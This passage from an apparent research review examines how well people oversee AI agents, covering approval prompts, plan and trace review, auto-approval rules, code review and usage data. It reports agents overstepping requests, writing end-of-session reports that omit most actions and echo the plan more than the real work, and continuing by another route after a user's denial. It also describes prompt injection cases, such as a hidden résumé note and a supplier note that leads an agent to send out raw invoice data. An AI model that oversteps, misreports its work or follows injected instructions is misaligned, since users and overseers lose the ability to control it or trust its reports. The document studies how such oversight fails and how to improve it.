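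Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised the agent. Tang and colleagues' figures show that people did better when supervising in ten tasks, equally well in four (100% in both conditions) and worse in two, although they write that supervision helped in 14. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice changes a result by about nine percentage points.

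The human supervisor also doesn't deserve all the credit for the 85%. In the earlier tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns by itself. On the other five websites it stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so these are the tasks where a person's judgment mattered most:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
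| Confusingly worded choice | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

These five average 54% with the agent and 33% without it. Supervision still seems to help, but people missed nearly half of the cases.

Supervisors often avoided a manipulation without recognising it. Many ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Supervisors were slightly less likely to report noticing a dark pattern than when they worked alone. Every website contained a dark pattern, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, and someone who abandoned every task at the first oddity would have appeared to perform very well.

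Tang and colleagues also found that supervisors concentrated on the agent's path and overlooked the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen people had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the screen showed what it was doing but not why. Supervisors nearly always checked the agent's work when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, but otherwise they mostly accepted what it did.

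People notice even less when an attacker has turned the agent against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents in nine scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a job applicant's résumé manipulated the agent helping to choose a candidate. 8.6% of participants perceived an attack and 2.7% correctly identified it, although 75.3% felt confident they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts were often more susceptible. These figures measure what people noticed, not what they approved or denied, so they aren't catch rates in the sense used here. Li and colleagues conclude that a good warning interrupts the user's work and is easy to check.

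### Why one study found 14% and the other 60%

The results of Anthropic and Yan don't contradict each other, because the two groups of people had very different jobs:

| | Anthropic | Yan, with a prompt for every action |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people outside the software industry |
| Bad actions | One per session | Seven of 18 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description |
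| Main job | A coding task | Supervising the assistant |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| False-alarm rate | Not published | 5.9% |

The frequency of bad actions may explain why the results differed. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad action per session, so the low-prevalence effect probably lowered their catch rate. Yan's participants saw an unrequested action every two or three prompts, so they could quickly learn that the assistant did things nobody had asked for. The frequency in most coding agents is probably closer to that in Anthropic's experiment, since few developers would keep using an agent that overreached in 39% of its actions.

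The wording of the prompts probably matters too. Anyone can understand "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but reviewers have to work out what a shell command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports of trouble with agents. Some of the commands were long and hard to interpret, while short ones such as "python3 setup.py" ran a script without showing what it did. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, but the danger may be clear to a security engineer and not to other reviewers.

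The two groups also had different instructions. Yan's participants knew their job was to supervise and had nothing else to do, while Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish and didn't know that their approvals mattered. Like those testers, developers usually see approval prompts in the middle of other work.

Session length explains only a small part of the gap between the two studies' catch rates. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous command appeared. But even testers who saw it early caught it only about 17% of the time. If fatigue were the main cause, their rate should have been much closer to Yan's 59.6%.

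Severity should have made a dangerous command easier to refuse than a $25 lounge pass, since most people would consider the command worse. But Yan's participants could refuse the pass simply because they didn't want it, without recognising it as overreach, and personal taste is less help with a shell command.

The two groups could even have been equally good at telling bad actions from acceptable ones. By the calculation above, this would be true if Anthropic's testers had denied only about one harmless command in 500. That rate is plausible for someone who wants to finish a coding task and has seen nothing go wrong so far.

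Neither experiment isolates the effect of the interface. Anthropic compared people with software, and all its testers saw the same kind of prompt. Yan's three designs differed in several ways at once, including when people decided and how many actions they saw. To measure that effect, researchers have to keep the task and the actions the same and change only the display.

### The same actions on four different screens

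Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to compare supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows what went into the file.

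Each participant used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests:

- A conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- A detailed prompt added the exact values, such as the file name and recipient.
- A log screen also showed the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order.
- A consequence screen contained the same facts as the log screen but connected them. Directly above the buttons, it explained that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor.

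The consequence screen didn't show whether the action broke the user's rules. People had to compare the action with the original instructions, which the screen showed word for word.

Hossain and colleagues report how many requests of each kind people approved, from which the catch rate, false-alarm rate and d′ follow:

| Screen | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
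| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33.2 seconds |

Both rates rise from each screen to the next, so people with more information also became more suspicious of harmless requests. If people with the conventional prompt had just become suspicious enough to deny 14.2% of harmless requests, without getting better at telling them from malicious ones, they would have caught about 57% of malicious requests. This rough estimate from pooled rates suggests that the remaining 19 points, from 57% to 76%, came from people getting better at telling the two apart.

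Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Whether connecting those facts also helped is less certain. People approved 29 of 120 malicious requests on the consequence screen and 39 of 120 on the log screen. The adjusted difference favours the consequence screen by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Each decision took about five seconds less on the consequence screen than on the log screen.

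When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 requests on each screen. Hossain and colleagues think a single sentence may be too short to explain how data moved through several files, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

Only 20 people used each screen in this experiment, all of them unpaid volunteers from social media, and the researchers did not preregister the analysis. Half of the requests were malicious, a share even further from ordinary use than in Yan's study. The statements on the consequence screen were also always correct. In practice, software has to work them out, and in a separate test the researchers' program detected 107 of 120 violations. If the program misses a violation, the reviewer may see a reassuring summary of a harmful action. Hossain and colleagues want a follow-up experiment to show people wrong or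 incomplete summaries and measure whether they notice.

Better screens also take longer to read. At 33.2 seconds per decision, a reviewer would need about five and a half hours to get through the 600 prompts that arrive each hour in the earlier example, compared with 2.7 hours using the conventional prompt. A team would probably have time to use the better screen for only a small share of its agents' requests.

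## Experiments on reviewing an agent's plan, trace and finished work

Reviewers without time to judge every action can instead judge larger pieces of work, such as the plan before the agent starts or the result when it has finished. The main experiments on this kind of review tested whether people notice mistakes, and only some of their findings apply to unauthorised actions.

### Approving a plan before it runs

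*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an AI assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Three of the plans were good and three had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plan before it ran, and about half could check each action and approve it, comment on it or replace it. Some participants could do both and some could do neither, which made four groups.

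The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% correctly trusted the good plans, but only 3% to 27% correctly distrusted the flawed ones. Most people trusted whatever plan they saw. Those who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the good ones, which makes d′ zero. Being able to edit the plans did not reliably improve people's judgment on any task.

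However, He and colleagues defined a flawed plan strictly. They marked down the plan for the credit card task, but when nobody edited it, the assistant still completed the task correctly more than 70% of the time, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome.

In a clearer test, the user wanted two currency exchanges, and the plan put both in one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one exchange out, and nobody got a correct result without editing the plan. Of the people who couldn't edit this plan, 80% to 89% trusted it. A tutorial had explained the one-action rule, but the plan included both exchanges and probably looked complete to anyone who wasn't thinking about the rule. Even among people who could edit the plan, only 10% to 13% ended with a correct result.

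Editing also damaged some good plans. In a task about setting alarms, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not check the actions. Across all six tasks, the assistant working alone got 54% right, compared with 47% when people could only edit plans, 53% when they could only check actions, and 56% when they could do both. None of these overall differences was statistically reliable.

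Checking actions helped most when the plan was good but the assistant carried it out badly. In a travel task, the assistant often selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of trips were right when it acted alone, compared with 22% to 23% when people checked each action, so most people who checked still ended up with the wrong trip.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than the models in current agents, so its success rates are out of date. The problem with the currency plan could easily persist, because a plan in ordinary language doesn't show which actions the agent will derive from it. He and colleagues suggest displaying the predicted action beside each step. In the currency task, the user would then have seen one exchange next to a step that described two.

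### A full trace of a web agent's work

After a task, a reviewer can compare what the agent planned with what it did. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for supervising an agent that uses a web browser, lets reviewers do this by showing the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can also edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve or reject actions that the agent can't undo.

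Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington ran three studies of how well people find errors in such a trace, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, because people who use slow agents usually want to do something else while they wait. The tasks were to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list a website's tuna appetisers, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Of the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 went wrong on the pizza task, 5 of 10 went wrong on the appetiser task, and 10 of 12 gave a wrong answer on the aquarium task.

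The most common problem in the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times. Participants noticed it three times but still did not arrive at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

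The ten wrong answers reflect the performance of both the person and the agent. Someone could notice an error and still fail to get the agent to correct it, so people may have missed fewer than ten of the 12 errors. Some participants also had doubts that they didn't pursue. One saw that the agent had taken its prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

The one failure in the pizza task shows a limit of the trace. A participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant needed to check the cart to catch the error, because reading the log more carefully would not have revealed it.

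### Why a reasonable process led people to accept wrong answers

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links to the evidence.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one that the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

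Participants judged answers to finished tasks, and the original trace was always available. Each display came with two wrong answers and one correct answer. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Display | Wrong answers identified | Correct answers identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
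| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but each display had its own set of tasks, and its tasks may have been easier to judge. People also spent over two minutes longer on each task with the specification than with the other displays, and they returned to the original trace more often, partly because the specification didn't show how the agent had reached its answer.

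People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked sensible. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A sensible process is some evidence of a correct answer, and participants found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a necessary step, but it is weak evidence when the agent chose the right steps and carried one out badly. In the aquarium example, the right steps are to look up the prices, multiply the daily ones by four visits, and subtract. A flowchart of these steps looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

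Some people also accepted a wrong answer because the display offered evidence for it, even though they had not looked at all the screenshots.

A list of assumptions can reveal a guess that a flowchart leaves out. It would show that the agent had estimated the youth price, and the reader could decide whether an estimate was good enough. The ticks beside the requirements are less reliable. The researchers prepared the displays by hand and ticked any requirement that the trace recorded as met, even when it wasn't. Software that built such a display from the trace alone would probably make the same mistake.

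### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a new display that combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Selecting a requirement, for example, took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the difference between the displays look smaller than it would be in daily use.

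Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With the new display, people rejected wrong answers faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right (g = 0.85).

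The published averages also reveal how many answers of each kind people got right:

| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence after accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

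People therefore caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays. The small gain in accuracy came from accepting two more correct answers.

With the original trace, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so a company could have asked for a second opinion whenever confidence was low. With the new display, this difference disappeared. The researchers suspect that the rows of green ticks were responsible.

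With 12 participants, all of these effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for the faster rejections runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for misplaced confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero.

Other evidence suggests a better display can at least help people find information faster. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), a display for long agent runs, eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about a trace, compared with 145 seconds with an existing display. But the questions were about what the agent had done, and a reviewer also has to judge whether the agent was right to do it.

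### Too much to read or too little to check

Participants in the first Magentic-UI study found the full trace repetitive and tiring to review. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because there was too much of it. One said that following the reasoning closely made them feel less like a user of AI and more like its maintainer.

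Coding agents usually end a session with a short report on their own work, which many developers read instead of the trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. Sessions with any tool calls averaged 65 of them. At 20 seconds per call, the reading time assumed earlier for a prompt, a developer would need about 22 minutes to review an average session's calls.

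The agent's report mentioned only six of the 65 actions, or about one in 11. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked a language model to reconstruct the log from the reports. The model recovered roughly a fifth, even though it only had to name types of action, such as reading a file or running a command. They did not test human readers, who might do better or worse.

A report should leave out most of the agent's actions, since few developers want to know about every file it opened, but the reader can't tell whether the omitted actions were all routine. The reports were no more complete in sessions where a person later had to correct the agent. The further the agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan compared with the actual work. A developer who checks the report against an approved plan could therefore be reassured when there is most reason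 to look at the log.

A summary hides a faulty step when its description of that step would be true with or without the fault. For example, "Compared the cost of passes and tickets" is accurate even if the agent guessed one of the prices. Adding "using an estimated youth price" would expose the problem in five words, but the writer has to know that this detail matters more than the hundreds of others. An agent that treated its guess as unimportant during the task may well leave it out of the summary.

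The new Magentic-UI display was meant to avoid the trade-off by linking each point in a summary to the details. This works if readers follow the right link, but they are unlikely to do so when the summary gives them no reason to doubt it.

For some dangerous actions, software could instead copy the exact commands from the log into every report. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 0.3% of tool calls, or about one for every five sessions, matched a list of irreversible commands such as deleting whole folders and overwriting shared code. Showing them all would take little space. Such a list would still miss an ordinary push to a public repository. The log must also contain enough detail to copy. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned.

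### Code that passes its checks

Many developers skip the trace and only check that the finished code works. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this protects them from defects. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a silent defect that the supplied checks did not detect, and in the other two it had an obvious defect that made the checks fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples, and ask the agent questions. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

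Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when the defect remained as when they had fixed it.

One task was to add up the charges on a member's account. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of this test, a participant had to consider how the code could mishandle refunds.

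Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test.)

Few participants did only the required checks. More failed at the next stage than at any other, because they reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without specifying what to look for. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not recognise what it meant.

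Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates varied even more between defects, from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor predictor of how people would do with other defects.

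After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions were correct. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks addressed the right risk, though they didn't check more often. Practice may account for some of this improvement, but the result lends some support to planting errors and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

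A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failing checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed the defect in one of 11. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and three more successes would have raised their rate from 9% to 36%. The researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a warning after one failure will do little to help a reviewer once the agent starts succeeding again.

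### Mistakes and unauthorised actions

These experiments tested whether people notice that an answer, a plan or a piece of code is wrong. But an agent can produce correct work and still do something unauthorised along the way, like the unrequested rewrite of the login page in the earlier example. To notice this, the reviewer has to compare the agent's actions with the request, because the quality of the result doesn't reveal it.

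The catch rates therefore don't apply to unauthorised actions. People had to understand Python and think of the right test to find a silent defect, but they may only need to see that the agent sent an email to recognise that nobody requested it. With a clear display, people could well catch a larger share of unauthorised actions than of silent defects.

Other differences make unauthorised actions harder to catch. Several participants in the first Magentic-UI study examined the trace only when something about the answer looked wrong, so a right answer would give them no such reason to look. An unauthorised action also may not make a test fail, so a reviewer who relies on visible failures may never start searching. If the action leaves no mark on the finished work, no review of that work can reveal it.

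The tendency to accept whatever looks reasonable probably does carry over. Overreach is often an attempt to be helpful, like the phone call to the airport that most of Yan's participants allowed. In a flowchart of the assistant's day, that call would look like a normal step between booking the ride and finishing the trip plans. A list of assumptions might make the call easier to question if it included the assumption that the user wanted the assistant to phone. An assumption that could only make the answer wrong in one task can raise a question of authority in another. If the aquarium agent only calculates a price, guessing where the family lives may lead to the wrong figure, but if it also buys the passes, it spends the family's money based on that guess.

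The trace, like a record made outside the agent, may also contain no evidence that an action was authorised. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history can record that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient. The reviewer then also needs the user's original instructions, and in an average coding session would have to compare 65 actions with them.

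## Usage data, interviews and surveys

In experiments, researchers show reviewers known mistakes and bad actions. Records of everyday use cover far more people, working on their own projects, but nobody knows how many of the agents' requests were bad. In interviews and surveys, people describe how they review, though they may make their reviewing sound better than it is.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

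In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, another Anthropic post put the figure at 97%. Neither post explains the change. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the people who often said no may have stopped using manual approval.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely than permission prompts. That is plausible, because a developer may see one plan and dozens of prompts during a task. But developers may also reject a plan because they want a new draft that takes a different approach, such as using another library, while a prompt to run the test suite leaves little room for such preferences.

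A rejected plan therefore isn't necessarily flawed, and the 248 participants in the earlier experiment rarely recognised flawed plans. Neither the 39% for plans nor the 97% for commands measures how often reviewers catch problems.

If the 97% pools everyone's prompts, a developer who answers 500 counts 50 times as much as one who answers ten. A minority of heavy users who approve everything could then raise the rate even if most people read what they approve. Data on how quickly people answer, and on whether they deny risky commands more often than routine ones, would help to settle how common reflexive approval is. The browser studies measured response times, so they provide more evidence about attention than a click-through rate alone would.

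### Prompts that never appear

Standing rules are more direct evidence of how much people want to review, since a user who writes an "allow" rule has decided not to look at the matching calls. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that allows shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules, which are about as broad. Anthropic does not specify whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with such a rule had in effect allowed any code. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of all active users had done so.

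Anthropic believes many people set up these broad rules for convenience. Some probably understood the risk and accepted it, while others may have thought a rule for Python was much narrower than a rule for everything, but the settings file looks the same in both cases.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, so nobody was approving individual actions in them. A developer has little reason to approve each command when the agent runs on a disposable machine with no access to anything valuable, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of these sessions ran on such machines. It also found that 62% of users had at some point either switched off prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Switching off prompts is a much more drastic choice than clicking "don't ask again", so the combined figure is hard to interpret.

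The 97% approval rate leaves out requests that rules allow automatically. Narrow rules exclude easy approvals, but a rule allowing all Python commands also excludes dangerous requests. The prompts counted in the rate could therefore be riskier or safer than the agent's requests as a whole.

### How supervision changes with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

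Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. The two trends fit that explanation, because someone who approves every action can object at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. But people also interrupt an agent to add information or because they have changed their minds, so the 9% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. An interruption also comes after the agent has started to act, which may be too late to prevent a deletion.

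The study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the trend may come from people switching to settings they had wanted all along. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. These users had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 by February, so the most experienced group consists of very heavy users. People who never came to trust the agent may have quit using it long before that, which would make trust seem to grow with experience even if no individual's trust had changed.

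### Harm in flagged sessions

Approval rates and settings describe what reviewers did, but not what happened as a result. To study outcomes, Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

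Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least severity 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested. This comparison is useful evidence because it measures actual harm instead of clicks, and because these users, unlike the testers in Anthropic's experiment, had something to lose. However, it doesn't establish that automatic review caused the lower rate.

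One difficulty is that the percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose that serious harm was equally common in both modes and occurred in 63 of every 100,000 sessions, all of which the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 automatic ones, the results would be:

| | Harmful sessions | All flagged sessions | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
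| Manual approval | 63 | 1,000 | 6.3% |
| Automatic review | 63 | 2,625 | 2.4% |

These counts are invented, and flagging could also have hidden a larger true difference. To rule out either possibility, readers would need the number of sessions in each mode and the share the systems flagged. Anthropic publishes neither, and nobody can calculate a margin of error without the number of flagged sessions.

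Users also chose their own mode, because automatic review was still optional at the time. Developers who work on production databases may have kept manual approval because mistakes there can do serious damage, and their sessions would then contain more severe harm however well they reviewed. People may also have used automatic review for longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage, and that could bias the comparison in the other direction. Random assignment would have removed both sources of bias.

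The model that graded the sessions may have had the same blind spots as the automatic reviewer, which is also a model. If both misread a vague request as permission for a deletion, the reviewer would allow the deletion and the grader would not count it as unrequested. This would make automatic review look better than it was. People could check this by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

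### When agents write more code than people can review

Many teams have a later safeguard, the pull request, which lets colleagues comment on a finished change before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this safeguard worked at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

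| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. A manager who watched only merges and reversals would have seen output double with little sign of trouble, while people looked at a much smaller share of the code.

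The total number of pull requests grew even faster than output per developer, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. Based on the percentages in the table, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers did more work than before, but their work grew more slowly than the amount of code. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

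An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Human review also fell partly because, late in the period, the company began sending some changes through automated review and approval. So the figures can't show how much less attentive individual reviewers became.

The stable reversal rate has several possible explanations. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the defects that lead to a reversal. Defects may also take longer to surface, or developers may repair them without undoing the whole change. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that in the week after a change labelled as AI-written was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. These developers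 seem to have been busier in general. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but that their measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The measures would also miss any overreach that left no mark on the finished code.

The company pushed AI unusually hard, and other organisations have kept more human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. It found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower.

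By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes where AI use was detectable and to 46% for changes where it wasn't. The second group probably included some AI-written code that nobody could identify. The measure would also fall if changes got longer and reviewers wrote as many comments on each one as before.

### What software practitioners report

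*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. In response, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose several answers, and some may well sometimes read carefully and sometimes skim. A third said they had become less careful over time.

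The answers aren't entirely consistent. When asked about their attention in general, 70.1% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, considerably more than said they read requests carefully. So at least a fifth claimed close attention but not careful reading. Some of them may look only at the part they consider important, since 31.8% said they check which file a request names and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title.

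This selective attention could also explain Anthropic's approval rate. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A developer who barely checks routine requests but examines every deletion would approve nearly everything and could still catch many dangerous commands. The approach fails when a dangerous request looks routine, such as a push to a repository that has become public. It may also work less well than people think, since Anthropic's testers caught only about one in seven commands that the company considered clearly dangerous.

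In the interviews, one practitioner with three hours to deliver a piece of work described shipping the generated code unread once it passed a test. Others relied on a restricted environment and gave the agent more freedom inside it.

Most respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%). Yet 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, which can expose sensitive data if nobody has checked the folder's contents. People who decide by permission type may therefore approve access they would refuse if the request named the data.

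The interviews also showed that "deny" is ambiguous. One practitioner refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by another method. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusal. A prompt could offer "don't run this command" and "don't try to reach this data by any means" as separate answers, and the second would have to apply to later calls too.

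The survey is small, and the researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media. More than half worked in Sweden or Brazil. Respondents described their own behaviour, and those who let agents run unsupervised may not want to admit it, even anonymously. The percentages are therefore evidence that careful reading, skimming and approval by default are all common, but they are less useful as estimates for all developers.

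### Predicting what a user would allow

If people tire of prompts, software could learn their preferences and answer for them. To test whether this is feasible, Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each of 20 requests, participants chose whether the assistant could share certain data: always, only this time, not this time, or never. Five of the requests included data that the task didn't need. Every question warned that the assistant might ask for too much.

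Participants also indicated which data they thought a task required, which separates sharing data they knew was unnecessary from misjudging what was necessary. When they correctly believed that data was unnecessary, they refused to share it 62.5% of the time. When they wrongly believed it was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, presumably in most cases to help with the task. A clearer list of the requested data would do little to help people who made this mistake unless it also correctly explained why the task needed each item.

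Oversharing isn't always serious. Participants shared the name of an online workspace in 88.9% of the cases where the task didn't need it, which may have seemed harmless. They were more protective of social security numbers, which they withheld 46.3% of the time, sometimes when the task couldn't be completed without them.

Wu and colleagues' assistant predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly by combining each person's earlier decisions with those of similar people. When it made only confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

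People had chosen to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time. The assistant did better than that only when it had the person's earlier decisions. Its accuracy was 66.9% with none of them and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier tasks.

The test also included only "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of participants' choices. Most of the time, participants wanted the assistant to ask again. They may have been undecided or wanted to judge each case separately, and the test didn't measure how well the assistant would handle those requests. When the user had said "never", the assistant would still have shared data in 15.2% of cases.

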